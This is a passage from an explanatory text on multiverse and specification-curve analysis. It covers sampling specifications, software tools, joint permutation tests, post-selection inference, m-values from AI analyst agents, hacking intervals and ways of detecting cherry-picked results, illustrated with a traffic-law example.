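Random samples are much worse at finding extremes. If one specification in a thousand gives a certain kind of result, a sample of 2,000 has a 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 14% chance of containing none of them. An analyst checking a published figure should therefore add the published specification to her sample. Even if it is the most extreme one she ran, the full set may contain a more extreme one. Options that appear in few specifications may also be nearly absent from a random sample. She can avoid this by drawing the same number of specifications for each option at the important forks, but the shares in her sample will then not match those in the full set.

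An analyst can also run some of the specifications and predict the rest. Short and colleagues describe machine-learning methods for doing this. In a simple version using the accident figures, the analyst starts from the announced −20.0% and changes one choice at a time. The five-year baseline raises the result by 12.7 points, young drivers by 7.5 and the longer follow-up by 2.5. Adding these together predicts +2.7% for the specification that makes all three changes, but the actual result is +1.2% because the choices interact. More sophisticated models can learn some interactions, but their predictions still need checking against specifications the analyst has run.

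Researchers have tested such sampling methods mainly on brain data. In 2025, Short and colleagues compared ways of sampling from 528 procedures for cleaning EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity, measured on the scalp). Findings from brain data may not carry over to surveys or accident records, which involve different analysis choices. Rohrer and colleagues still treat the best way to sample as an open question.

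### Software

Short and colleagues list eight free tools for running or plotting multiverse analyses. Four of them cover most needs.

**specr**, a package for the programming language R, is the simplest. The analyst lists the options for the outcome, the predictor, the controls, the subgroups and the type of model, and the package builds the combinations, runs them and draws the curve. Data-cleaning choices don't fit these categories so easily, so she may have to prepare the alternative versions of the data herself. The package also combines the controls automatically, turning Nettle's two controls into four sets. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to include a collider without thinking about it.

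MU Collective's **multiverse** package, also for R, can vary any part of an analysis. Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle (2024) explain how it works in *The multiverse of universes*, using a study of whether changes in people's sense of purpose affect their health. The analyst writes her code once and, at each fork, replaces the line or expression with a `branch()` command that lists the alternatives. Once she has finished, the package works out the combinations and runs them. In their example, nine forks with two options each gave 2⁹ = 512 specifications. The package's manual also describes a command that restricts which options can occur together, which an analyst could use to rule out inconsistencies like the mismatched cycle lengths in the fertility data.

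**Boba** does a similar job for analyses in any programming language. The analyst writes a template, and Boba generates a separate script for each specification. Its plotting tool highlights the forks that affect the result most and compares each model's predictions with the data. In the hurricane analysis, it showed that almost all the largest estimates came from models that fitted badly. These models never predicted fewer than three deaths, although many storms in the data killed fewer. This is a good reason to distrust those estimates, although a good fit would not be a reason to trust them.

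**Milliways** (Sarma, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is for people reading someone else's analysis. Its four linked panels show the results, the choices behind them, the code and the data. A reader can remove an option she considers unjustified and see what remains. In a demonstration using invented data on social media and depression in teenagers, with 192 specifications, the reader notices that the result depends on whether the model controls for physical activity, and she knows enough about the subject to recognise this variable as a collider.

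Sarma and colleagues also wanted to separate the uncertainty that comes from chance within each specification from the uncertainty that comes from the choice between specifications. They think Boba mixes the two. Milliways shows the first kind with a curve of the p-value for every possible effect size, so a horizontal cut at 0.05 marks the 95% confidence interval. If the reader decides that several options are equally good, the program merges their curves into a single shape that shows only the outer limits, not how the specifications are distributed inside them. Five researchers who already knew about multiverse analysis could do the intended tasks with the program, but this is little evidence of how ordinary readers would manage.

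### Why the share is not a probability

Ten of the twelve accident specifications show a fall. This does not mean that there is an 83% chance that accidents really fell, or that the law worked. Hall and colleagues call this mistake an illusion of probability, and they suspect that many readers make it, partly because histograms and similar plots normally show probabilities.

The share depends on which options the analyst lists. Five of the twelve specifications, or 42%, show a fall of at least 10%. If she added two more reasonable baselines, the means of 2020–21 and of 2018–21, she would have twenty specifications from the same accident records. Six of them, or 30%, would show a fall that large. If Nettle had left out the average of the two hands, the share of significant results in the tomboy study would have risen from a third to a half.

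The specifications also overlap, because all twelve use the rates for 2021 and 2022. If the police failed to record some accidents in 2022, all twelve would make the law look better than it was, and they would agree because they share the same faulty number. Short and colleagues warn that such overlap can look like robustness, and recommend that researchers measure and report how similar their specifications' data sets are.

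Some specifications are also better than others. A single unusually bad year is probably the worst of the three baselines, but each specification that uses it counts as much as any other. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that some specifications may deserve more weight, but Hall and colleagues knew of no published analysis that had tried to weight them. Even if all twelve had shown a fall, that would not prove the law caused it, because none controls for petrol prices or compares the city with a place that had no new law.

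Hall and colleagues recommend treating the result of every justified specification as a possible answer, however few other specifications agree with it. A result doesn't become more likely by turning up often. To dismiss one, the analyst has to find fault with the specification that produced it. For all drivers in the first two years, falls of 4.4%, 7.8% and 17.5% all remain possible. The analyst can reject the 17.5% by arguing that one bad year is a poor guide to what would have happened without the law, but not by pointing out that the other two figures are smaller.

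This reading is safer, but Rohrer and colleagues note that it makes sense only if every specification is justified. A single unjustified one can widen the range of possible answers. Adding specifications can never narrow the range, so a more thorough analyst will tend to reach a vaguer conclusion. In the hurricane data, twelve extra deaths would remain possible until someone rejected the badly fitting models. Rohrer and colleagues think the reading is usually unattractive even when every specification is justified. They find it hard to blame readers or authors for slipping back into counting, because researchers are rewarded for papers that confirm something. The range also doesn't show how often twelve results like the city's would occur by chance if the law had done nothing. Answering that requires a test of the whole set.

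## Testing all the results together

Ten of the city's twelve specifications show a fall in accidents. The specifications overlap, so one bad year, 2021, pushes all twelve towards a fall. Treating each result as a separate coin toss therefore overstates the evidence, because it implies that ten or more falls would turn up only 1.9% of the time if the law did nothing. A joint test allows for the overlap when it checks whether the whole set of estimates is more extreme than chance would produce if there were no effect.

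Some researchers count significant results as if each specification were an independent test. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, a study of brain waves in people with ADHD, ran 576 specifications for each effect. Chance alone should make about 5% of unrelated tests significant, so the researchers used a binomial test to calculate how far above 5% the share of significant results had to be. For a subset of 288 specifications, the threshold was 7.6%. But suppose the 288 fell into twelve unrelated groups of 24 practically identical specifications. One fluke would then make 24 specifications significant, or 8.3% of the subset, which is above the threshold. The chance of at least one fluke is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The twelve groups are hypothetical, but specifications that differ only in, say, the frequency range do use recordings of the same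 people's brains.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports negative estimates in 198 of its 200 specifications. It does not treat the number of significant estimates as evidence, because the specifications are highly dependent on one another and the curve does not correct for that.

### Shuffling the data

No simple formula gives the right threshold, because the specifications are neither independent nor parts of a single model. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore create data in which they know there is no effect, and look at the curves that such data produce. For an experiment, the joint test has four steps:

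1. Shuffle the column that holds the randomly assigned variable and leave the other columns alone.
2. Rerun every specification on the shuffled data.
3. Summarise the resulting curve in one number, such as the median estimate.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the share of shuffles whose number is at least as extreme as the one from the real data.

Shuffling breaks any link between the variable and the outcome but preserves the trends, skew and correlations in the rest of the data. It also preserves the overlap between specifications, since they all run on the same shuffled data. The share in step 4 is the p-value for the whole curve.

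The city's analyst can't do this with one city, but suppose the government had picked three of six towns at random for the new law. The table shows the percentage change in each town's accident rate against three baselines.

| Town | Against last year | Against the last three years | Against the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (law) | −20 | −8 | −4 |
| B (law) | −12 | −9 | −7 |
| C (law) | −9 | −2 | +1 |
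| D | −10 | −5 | −3 |
| E | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| F | +2 | +3 | +4 |

In each column, the estimate is the mean change in the towns with the law minus the mean change in the others. The three estimates are −10.0, −5.3 and −3.7 points, with a median of −5.3. The government could have drawn three towns in 20 ways, so the analyst can go through them all instead of shuffling at random. The median would have been further from zero, at 7.3 points in either direction, if the government had drawn A, B and D or C, E and F. Drawing D, E and F instead of A, B and C would have given a median of the same size as the real one, with the opposite sign.

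Simonsohn and colleagues give ties half weight, so the p-value is

p = (m + t/2) / B

where B is the number of shuffles, m is the number with a more extreme result than the real data, and t is the number that tie with it. For the six towns, p = (2 + 2/2) / 20 = 0.15. Ties are common when the summary number can take only a few values. Counting them all would make the test too cautious, and ignoring them would make it too lenient.

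The rule is easy to get wrong. *Using Multiverse Analysis to Highlight Differences in Convergent Correlation Outcomes*, which compares cognitive tests using 2,220 specifications, describes finding the share of 500 shuffled medians that were equal to or greater than the real one, then halving the whole share. If 40 of the 500 were greater and none tied, the formula above would give p = 0.08, but halving the whole share would give 0.04.

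### Summarising a curve in one number

In the 2015 version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues use three summary numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the dominant sign, and the share that have the dominant sign and are statistically significant. The dominant sign is the sign that most estimates from a data set have, so a curve with 80% negative estimates is treated as just as lopsided as one with 80% positive estimates.

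Even when there is no effect, most estimates from one data set usually have the same sign because the estimates overlap. In the six towns, all three estimates agree in sign in 14 of the 20 possible draws, whereas three independent estimates would agree in about five. All three baselines show a larger fall in the towns with the law, but this is weak evidence. No draw can exceed three out of three, so all 14 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives p = (14/2) / 20 = 0.35.

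The 2020 version replaces the share with the dominant sign. Simonsohn and colleagues there use the average Z-value, where a Z-value is roughly the distance of an estimate from zero in standard errors. This is closely related to a statistic called Stouffer's Z, which combines K results as

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

Five independent studies with z = 1.5 each would give a combined Z of 3.35 and a p-value below 0.001. Five copies of the same analysis would also give 3.35, although they provide no more evidence than one analysis with z = 1.5 and p = 0.13. A joint test compares the combined Z with those from the resampled data, so duplicating an analysis doesn't make the result more significant.

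### When nobody assigned anything at random

Most economic and political data don't come from experiments. Shuffling union membership levels among countries would break their link to welfare spending, but also their link to everything else that differs between countries. For such data, researchers usually keep the rows intact and subtract the estimated effect from the outcome.

*Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* sets out the procedure. The researchers first run all K specifications on the real data, which gives an estimate b̂ₖ for each one. They then create a new outcome for each specification,

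yₖ* = yₖ − b̂ₖ × xₖ

where x is the variable whose effect they want to test. Suppose a specification estimates that each extra point of union membership adds 0.2 points of social spending. The analyst subtracts 0.2 times each country's union membership from its spending, and the same specification then gives an estimate of exactly zero. Next she draws rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until she has a sample as large as the original. Some rows appear twice and others not at all. She runs all K specifications on the same drawn rows, which preserves their overlap, and counts the significant results. After 500 rounds, the p-value is the share of samples with at least as many significant results as the real data.

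The *boot_null* function in specr runs this procedure on 500 samples by default. That takes 864,000 regressions for the 1,728 hurricane specifications. For the 396 million welfare-state regressions, it would take almost 200 billion, so an analyst would have to test a random sample of the specifications instead.

### Hurricane names and job applications

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the test to three published claims, one from the hurricane study and two from a 2004 field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. The economists answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly giving some distinctively Black names, such as Jamal and Lakisha, and others names such as Greg and Emily. They concluded that applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks and gained less from a better résumé.

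Simonsohn and colleagues tested each conclusion with 90 specifications, combining two regression models, three samples (everyone, men only, women only) and fifteen measures of résumé quality. The table gives their 2015 results, with p-values from 500 shuffles.

| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | With the predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
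| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.130) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

In the hurricane data, 425 of the 500 data sets with shuffled names had at least 37 significant results, the number found with the real names, so p = 425/500 = 0.85. Almost 99% of the estimates with the real names had the predicted sign, but about one in six shuffled data sets was at least as lopsided.

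The test assumes that any hurricane could have received any name. This is doubtful because, as Simonsohn and colleagues point out in their 2020 supplement, all hurricanes before 1979 had names of one gender. Shuffling names across the whole period therefore creates assignments of names that could not have happened. Shuffling only within each naming period would respect the rules, but they don't report doing so. The p-value of 0.85 means that the data look like data with no effect, but with only 94 storms, the test could have missed a small effect.

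The callback result is much stronger. None of the 500 shuffles had a median gap as large as the real one, or as many significant results, so Simonsohn and colleagues report p < 0.002 (fewer than one in 500). The share of estimates with the predicted sign gives only p = 0.125, even though all 90 agree. No shuffle can do better than 90 out of 90, so this p-value comes entirely from shuffles that tied the real result. About a quarter of the shuffles must have produced 90 estimates with the same sign, so agreement on the sign is weak evidence when the specifications are this similar.

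The result for the claim about better résumés depends on which of the three statistics is used. A researcher who reported only the median would have a significant finding (p = 0.03), but one who reported only either of the others would not. Someone who picks the statistic after seeing the p-values can therefore p-hack the joint test itself. Multiplying 0.03 by three, a crude correction for having three tries, gives 0.09. The 0.03 is also imprecise because it comes from only 500 shuffles, and a full enumeration could plausibly give anything from about 0.015 to 0.045. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that a better résumé significantly helped applicants with other names but did not significantly help those with Black names. They had not tested whether the two benefits differed, and according to the supplement, the difference was not significant in either of the specifications they published.

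The 2020 article and the working version both conclude that one of the three findings is robust, one is weak and one is not robust at all.

### When the individual tests are faulty

Shuffling or resampling also protects against specifications whose own p-values are wrong. The supplement demonstrates this with a simulation of Poisson regression, a model for counts such as deaths or accidents. The model assumes the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and its p-values can be far too small when the counts don't.

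Simonsohn and colleagues generated counts that did not follow a Poisson distribution and had no relationship with a variable x. Their simulated analyst could not observe x but had five stand-ins for it, each correlated with x at 0.85, and ran a Poisson regression on each. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, instead of 5%. When the analyst tested the five together by resampling, the false-positive rate was at or just above 5% for each of the three summary statistics. The joint test works because the same faulty model runs on the real and resampled data, so any exaggeration of significance affects both and the comparison is still fair.

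In a second simulation, x did affect the counts. The joint test then detected the effect more often than any of the five regressions alone, and Stouffer's Z did best. But the five stand-ins were equally good, which a real analyst can't assume.

### Which specifications are significant

A researcher who rejects the joint null hypothesis can claim that there is an effect in at least one specification, but she can't tell from the test which one. Picking a significant estimate from the curve and reporting its ordinary p-value would still be cherry-picking.

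One remedy is to correct the p-value of the specification the researcher picks. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes a way to do this using the smallest p-value across all specifications. In each shuffle, the researcher runs every specification and records the smallest p-value. If her best specification had p = 0.01, but 12% of the shuffles produced a p-value of 0.01 or less in at least one specification, the adjusted p-value is 0.12. This means that if there were no real effect and she always reported her best result, she would get a p-value of 0.01 or less about 12% of the time. The method needs a suitable way to shuffle, which the paper warns is not always easy, or even possible, to find.

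Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, developed a method that works for a wide range of regression models without shuffling any variable. For each observation i, the analyst predicts both the variable of interest x and the outcome y from the control variables, and multiplies what is left over. In the simplest case, apart from a constant, the test statistic is

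S = (1/√n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

where x̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the predictions and n is the number of observations. If x raises y, observations with more x than expected tend to have more y than expected too, so most of the products are positive. With no effect, positive and negative products balance out on average. The analyst then flips the sign of each product at random, adds them up again and repeats this many times. If the original sum is larger in absolute value than 95% of the sums (after adjusting each for its standard deviation), the result is significant at the 5% level.

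To test many specifications together, the analyst applies the same flips to all of them, so the test accounts for their overlap. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, describe three questions this can answer about which specifications have a real association: "at least one?", "how many?" and "which ones?". A single p-value for the whole set answers the first, as in a specification curve. For the second, the method gives a lower bound. The analyst might be able to say with 95% confidence that at least 60 of 100 specifications have a real association, but not which 60. For the third, each specification gets an adjusted p-value.

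Under the rule behind the adjusted p-values, an analyst with three specifications may call the first one significant only if she can reject the null hypothesis for the first alone, for the first and second together, for the first and third together, and for all three. With many specifications there are too many groups to test each one, so statisticians use shortcuts. The rule keeps the chance of making any false claim at 5% or less, whichever specifications have real associations, while the specification-curve test guarantees this only when none of them do.

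As a result, a researcher can run every specification, look at the results, choose her favourite and honestly report its adjusted p-value. Girardi and colleagues require that every specification be reasonable and that she fix the list before the analysis. The guarantee no longer holds if she adds specifications until one survives the correction.

Girardi and colleagues also argue that, for non-experimental data, the older test is valid only for linear regression, and that nobody has formally described its statistical properties. Resampling did work outside linear regression in the Poisson simulation, but that was a single artificial case. PIMA has better theoretical support for count data from an observational study.

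The original PIMA assumes that observations are independent, which is false when a study measures the same people or towns repeatedly. Vesely and Andreella extend it by fitting a model within each person or town, reducing each to a single number and flipping the signs of those numbers. The guarantee is only approximate and improves with the number of people or towns, so the method would not help an analyst who has data on only one town.

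### Objections to a single p-value

Rohrer and colleagues repeat a concern raised by the psychologist Richard Artner in 2022 that the joint null hypothesis may not be sensible and may not match how researchers read the result. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect in any specification, so even a tiny effect in a few of them makes it false. Someone reading about job discrimination wants to know how large the gap in callbacks is and whether it appears in most analyses. The median estimate helps with the first question, and PIMA's lower bound helps with the second. Neither helps if the specifications have different estimands, which need separate tests.

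Weak specifications can also hide a real effect. Suppose that only three of the fifteen measures of résumé quality capture what employers care about. The other twelve would pull the median towards zero and add non-significant results, so the joint test could miss a difference that the three good measures would have shown. This may be why the third claim in the table looks weak, though the test can't distinguish this from little or no effect. The p-value remains valid because the shuffled curves contain the same poor measures, but the test is more likely to miss a real effect. A critic who wants a finding to disappear can exploit this by adding poor specifications. It is better to exclude them in advance, using the distinction that Del Giudice and Gangestad draw between equivalent and non-equivalent options.

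A more serious problem is that every specification may share the same bias. If a hundred towns adopted the traffic law because they had just had a bad year, instead of by drawing lots, accidents would probably fall against every baseline that includes that year, even if the law did nothing. The joint test would give a very small p-value, and it would be right to conclude that chance alone does not explain the fall, but the law would not be the cause. PIMA has the same limitation. In the insurer example, the association between the course and accidents is real in the model that controls for the discount, so that result would stay significant after correcting for multiple tests.

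Random assignment removes this bias, which is a good reason to trust the callback result more than a similar curve from survey data, but it does not remove every ambiguity. Simonsohn and colleagues note that hurricane names may differ in more than gender, since Adolf sounds more harmful than Angel. Names on a résumé can also carry other associations, and all 90 specifications used the same names.

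Rohrer and colleagues think that trying to get a "correct" p-value distracts from useful scientific goals, and that hundreds of analyses can create a false sense of certainty because nobody can criticise each one. They see a multilevel model as the natural next step, since it would estimate the variation between analyses instead of testing it against zero. Still, the joint test is clearly better than counting significant results. In the hurricane study, it showed that getting 1,704 estimates with the same sign was not unusual.

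A joint test also can't show whether someone cherry-picked the reported estimate, because the whole curve may be significant even when that estimate is its most extreme point. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) addresses this question with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

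## Telling a cherry-picked result from a fragile one

A specification curve shows that the city announced the largest of its twelve possible falls in accidents, but not whether someone chose that figure because it was the largest. The curve contains only the results of the twelve analyses, so it would look the same if the city had chosen its baseline out of habit.

Anyone with the data can check whether a result is fragile, because fragility depends on the data and the set of reasonable specifications. Cherry-picking depends on what the researcher did and why. The city's 20% is fragile even if nobody cherry-picked it. Conversely, a researcher who ran all 90 specifications of the job-application experiment and published the widest gap in callbacks would be cherry-picking, even though the gap is robust.

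The researchers who coined the term "multiverse analysis" wrote in 2016 that it is not a formal test of selective reporting. Rohrer and colleagues call it "not forensic" because it requires no record of the analyses a researcher ran and no guess about which ones they would have run on other data. In their view, the garden of forking paths describes how researchers, themselves included, work when they don't preregister, and is not an accusation of misconduct.

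### How much an extreme position proves

A result's position on the specification curve can still be evidence of cherry-picking. Analysts who choose results for their size will report extreme ones more often than analysts who don't, so we can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an extreme result was cherry-picked.

Suppose 1,200 cities pass the same law and have the same accident records. In 10% of them (120 cities), the analyst runs all twelve specifications and picks the largest fall. The other 1,080 analysts are honest, and each is equally likely to report any of the twelve, so about 90 of them report the largest fall by luck. That makes 210 cities announcing a 20% fall, of which 120, or 57%, picked it. In general, if a share s of analysts pick the most extreme result and a share q of the honest ones report it anyway, the probability that an extreme report was a pick is

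s / (s + (1 − s)q)

Now suppose that analysts conventionally compare the last year before a law with the first year after it, so half of the honest ones, or 540, report that specification. The data, curve and announcement are the same as before, but only 120 of the 660 announcements, or 18%, are now cherry-picked.

| Analysts who pick the largest fall | 1 in 12 honest analysts report it | Half of honest analysts report it | All honest analysts report it |
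|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 57% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 84% | 46% | 30% |

In the last column, the announcement leaves the probability where it started, because honest and dishonest analysts would report the same number.

The equal-chance assumption is most misleading in large sets. If 10% of analysts cherry-pick and honest ones are equally likely to report any of 1,728 specifications, there is a 99.5% probability that the most extreme result was cherry-picked. But someone could expand the accident analysis from 12 specifications to 1,728 by adding controls and outlier rules that analysts hardly ever use. The calculation would then imply that the city almost certainly cherry-picked its result, even though the expansion had revealed nothing new about the city.

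The value of q therefore has to come from evidence outside the curve, such as the city's earlier announcements. If they always compared single years, an honest analyst would probably have done so again, but if they used three-year means until this law, the 20% looks more suspicious. In the fertility research, Durante and her collaborators used five different definitions of fertile and non-fertile days in five papers between 2011 and 2015, so habit alone doesn't explain the definition in the 2013 paper. They may have had a scientific reason for each change, so this doesn't show that they picked the definition for its result. They also used the same definition in both of the 2013 studies, which left them less freedom than choosing one for each study would have.

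The calculation also needs an assumption about how dishonest analysts choose which result to report. Some might avoid the most conspicuous one. If the 120 spread themselves evenly over the four specifications with the 2021 baseline, only 30 of them would report the 20% fall, alongside the 90 honest analysts. The probability that this result was cherry-picked would drop from 57% to 25%. It would also be 25% for the falls of 17.5%, 12.5% and 11.5%, up from zero under the first model.

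### The m-value

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* replaces the twelve equally likely results with a large sample of analyses run by AI agents. Let t₀ be the reported claim, such as an estimate or a Z-value, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a distribution Π of acceptable analyses of the same data. The m-value is

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. If Π gives equal weight to the twelve accident specifications, the city's claim has Pr(T ≤ −20.0) = 1/12 and m = 0.17. This is the lowest m-value possible with twelve equally weighted specifications, so the measure needs many analyses to be useful.

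An m-value is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies instead of the data. A claim can have p = 0.0001 and m = 0.5 if many other analyses find an equally strong effect.

The m-value doesn't measure fragility either. If the twelve falls had ranged from 18% to 20%, the 20% would still have m = 0.17, although every analysis would have supported the city. A result in the middle of a distribution that straddles zero has a high m-value, but many other specifications give the opposite sign.

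The paper estimates Π by a method it calls the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of imaginary researchers, some with opposing beliefs about the question and one with no stated belief.
2. Several AI analysts work from each description. Each runs ten rounds of ten specifications and logs all of them.
3. A different AI model reviews the specifications and rejects those with a serious methodological error.
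4. The m-value of a published claim is twice the share of the remaining specifications that are at least as extreme in the same direction.

The question in the 2026 test was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The analysts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reviewer on GPT-5.4. Sixty runs produced about 6,000 specifications for roughly $100, and 4,392 passed the review.

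The researchers then computed m-values for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported in a many-analysts study of the same question. If the human analyses had been random draws from the AI collection, 5% would have had m < 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the AI analysts' significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

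That reading depends on what honest teams would have reported. The paper proves that m-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if each report is a random draw from Π. This is the equal-chance assumption again, with 4,392 specifications instead of twelve. The researchers had instructed the AI analysts to vary the outcome, sample, model and controls systematically, so the collection shows which analyses are possible but not how often an honest analyst would choose each. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the AI analysts never tried. Teams also reported about 21 analyses each on average, so a single team with an unusual but honest method could put twenty results in the tail. The paper's test for an even spread treats all the analyses as independent, which exaggerates the evidence.

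Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 as the analyst left the ranking of the human reports nearly unchanged (a correlation of 0.93). The two collections also agreed for 93% of the reports on whether m was below 0.05, though a method that never flagged anything would have agreed with the first collection 86.5% of the time. The review in step 3 is less reliable. On a sample of 40 analyses, the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts 28 times, while a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed 31 times.

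The paper reports no test on deliberately cherry-picked analyses, so nobody knows how often the m-value would wrongly flag an honest analyst or fail to flag a dishonest one. It also notes that the result depends on the model, the descriptions and the prompts, and recommends fixing and reporting all three. For now, a low m-value is a good reason to ask why a team chose its analysis, but weak evidence that the team selected it for the result.

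### Hacking intervals

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) defines a hacking interval as the range from the smallest to the largest value of a statistic that an analyst could reach with a permitted set of choices. "Hacking" here means an honest researcher's choice between reasonable options. Calculating the interval doesn't require a model of honest behaviour. For the law's effect on all drivers in the first two years, with the three baselines as the permitted choices, the interval runs from −17.5% to −4.4%.

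This is a prescriptively constrained interval, because the analyst lists the permitted choices. She doesn't always have to run them all. Coker and colleagues describe a study by Noor-E-Alam and Rudin of whether smoking causes bone fractures. The usual approach is to pair each smoker with a similar non-smoker, but there are many ways to form the pairs. Noor-E-Alam and Rudin ruled out any pairing that matched very different people, then used an optimisation program to find the least favourable of the rest. Among pairings in which at least 30 pairs contained one person with a fracture and one without, the highest possible p-value was 0.003, so an analyst could not have obtained a non-significant result by choosing among them.

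When the choices are too varied to list, the analyst can use a tethered interval, which allows any model that fits the observed data well enough. She measures the misfit with a loss function and sets a limit on it. Suppose she models the five years before the law as a constant rate and uses the sum of squared differences from the yearly rates as the loss. The best constant is the mean, 51.8, with a loss of 92.8. If she allows a loss up to 10% higher, the baseline can be anywhere from 50.4 to 53.2, and the fall in the first two years is between 1.9% and 6.9%. With a limit of 20%, the fall is between 0.7% and 7.9%. A baseline of 60, the rate in 2021, has a loss of 429, so the 17.5% fall it gives is far outside both intervals.

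The tethered interval excludes the city's baseline without anyone having to argue about motives, but it assumes that the underlying rate was constant. If accidents had permanently risen to a new level in 2021, the interval would exclude the right answer. The analyst also has to choose the limit on the loss. When the loss function corresponds to a likelihood (the probability of the data under a given model), a suitable limit makes the tethered interval identical to a standard type of confidence interval, so the analyst can set the limit using the usual 95% convention.

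If a hacking interval is narrow, the analyst's motives hardly matter, because no permitted choice of analysis could have changed the result much. A wide interval shows that she could have cherry-picked the result, but not whether she did. Coker and colleagues suggest that if the interval is wide but the published studies all report similar results, researchers in that field may share a bias. A shared convention could produce the same pattern, however, so inferring bias also requires knowing why researchers choose their methods.

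### When the set of specifications is the selected part

Treating a fragile result as cherry-picked can be unfair to an honest researcher. Jung and colleagues' finding about hurricane names is fragile, but dropping the deadliest storms was not suspicious in itself, since two of the published critiques also objected to including extreme storms. A reader who only wants to know whether to believe the finding just needs to know that it is fragile. Whether it was cherry-picked matters for judging the researchers, or for deciding how far to trust other results of theirs that nobody can rerun.

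The opposite error is to clear a cherry-picked result because it looks typical of a set of specifications chosen to support it. Suppose the city's analyst reports a multiverse analysis. She uses only the figures for all drivers, since the law applies to everyone, and only baselines from the last three years, since older figures may not reflect current traffic. Her baselines are 2021, the mean of 2020–21 and the mean of 2019–21, and she keeps both follow-up periods. All six specifications show a fall of at least 7.8%, and the median fall is 11.2%. Each choice is defensible, but together they leave out every result unfavorable to the city.

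She can also make the 20% fall look less extreme by adding near-duplicate specifications. Suppose she adds to the original twelve another ten that differ from the announced one only in the date on which she counts licence holders, and half of them give a slightly larger fall. Six of the 22 specifications now show a fall at least as large as the announced one, and its m-value rises from 0.17 to 0.55. The rule against duplicates excludes these variants, but a reader has to notice that they are duplicates. If she varied the exact outlier rule and the type of regression instead, the padding would be much harder to spot.

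Rohrer and colleagues add that researchers may leave out a whole multiverse analysis if it doesn't support their conclusion, as already happens with robustness checks. They also describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three surveys of teenagers and disagreed about whether the link between technology use and well-being was small or substantial. The set of specifications a team chooses can affect the answer even if the team acts in good faith.

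### Evidence from outside the curve

Researchers can also look for traces of selection directly. A p-curve is a histogram of the significant p-values in a group of studies. If there were no real effects and nobody selected results, values below 0.05 would be equally common. Real effects make very small values more common, while some kinds of p-hacking leave a pile just under 0.05. A t-curve is a similar histogram of t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors, and it can include non-significant results.

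*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) proves with a simple example that some selection cannot be detected from either curve. Suppose true effects vary between studies in a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error. Each researcher obtains two t-statistics, each equal to the true effect plus normal noise, and reports the larger. The reported number is then a normal variable (the effect) plus the larger of two normal variables (the noise). Now suppose researchers in a second field report honestly, and the true effects there are distributed like the larger of two normal variables, while the noise is normal. The sum has the same distribution, so the t-curves are identical. But the average true effect is zero in the first field and, if the two noise terms are independent, 0.56 standard errors in the second.

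Faridani extends this to a researcher who reports the largest of k results with a common correlation ρ. The selection is undetectable if the true effects contain a normal component with a variance s² of at least

(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

The minimum s² is 0.92 for twelve independent results but only 0.09 for twelve results correlated at 0.9. Specifications run on the same data tend to be highly correlated, so cherry-picking among them is especially easy to miss.

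Given enough data, p-hacking is always detectable if researchers look for a larger result only when their first one isn't significant, because this makes the t-curve jump at the significance threshold. Faridani's test found distortions beyond what chance and rounding could explain in 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. This is good evidence that selection occurred somewhere in those articles, but it doesn't identify which ones. The test found no such distortions in 17,680 t-statistics from large medical trials, though that doesn't prove everyone reported honestly, because undetectable selection would produce the same result.

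A preregistered plan gives evidence about a single study, because readers can compare it with the published analysis. If the city's plan specified a three-year mean and its announcement used 2021, readers would know that the city had switched and could ask why. The reason might be innocent, such as an error in the older records. A vague plan "to compare accidents before and after the law" would not reveal a switch, because it permits all twelve specifications.

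A log of the analyses shows which results the analyst had seen when she chose one to report. The dishonest analysts in the Bayesian example had to run the other specifications first, so a complete log with a single analysis would rule out that kind of picking. It would be much more likely if the log showed all twelve and the analyst reported the largest fall. Human researchers rarely record every analysis they try, but AI analysts can do so automatically. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* uses such logs to separate bias in which analyses an AI analyst tried from bias in which one it reported.

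A log is only useful if it is complete. Someone can start an AI analyst ten times, keep the run with the best result and delete the other nine logs. Even a complete list of statistical tests can miss a forking path, such as using a plot to choose between two groups of drivers, so an auditor would also need a record of the plot.

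## How psychologists have used these methods

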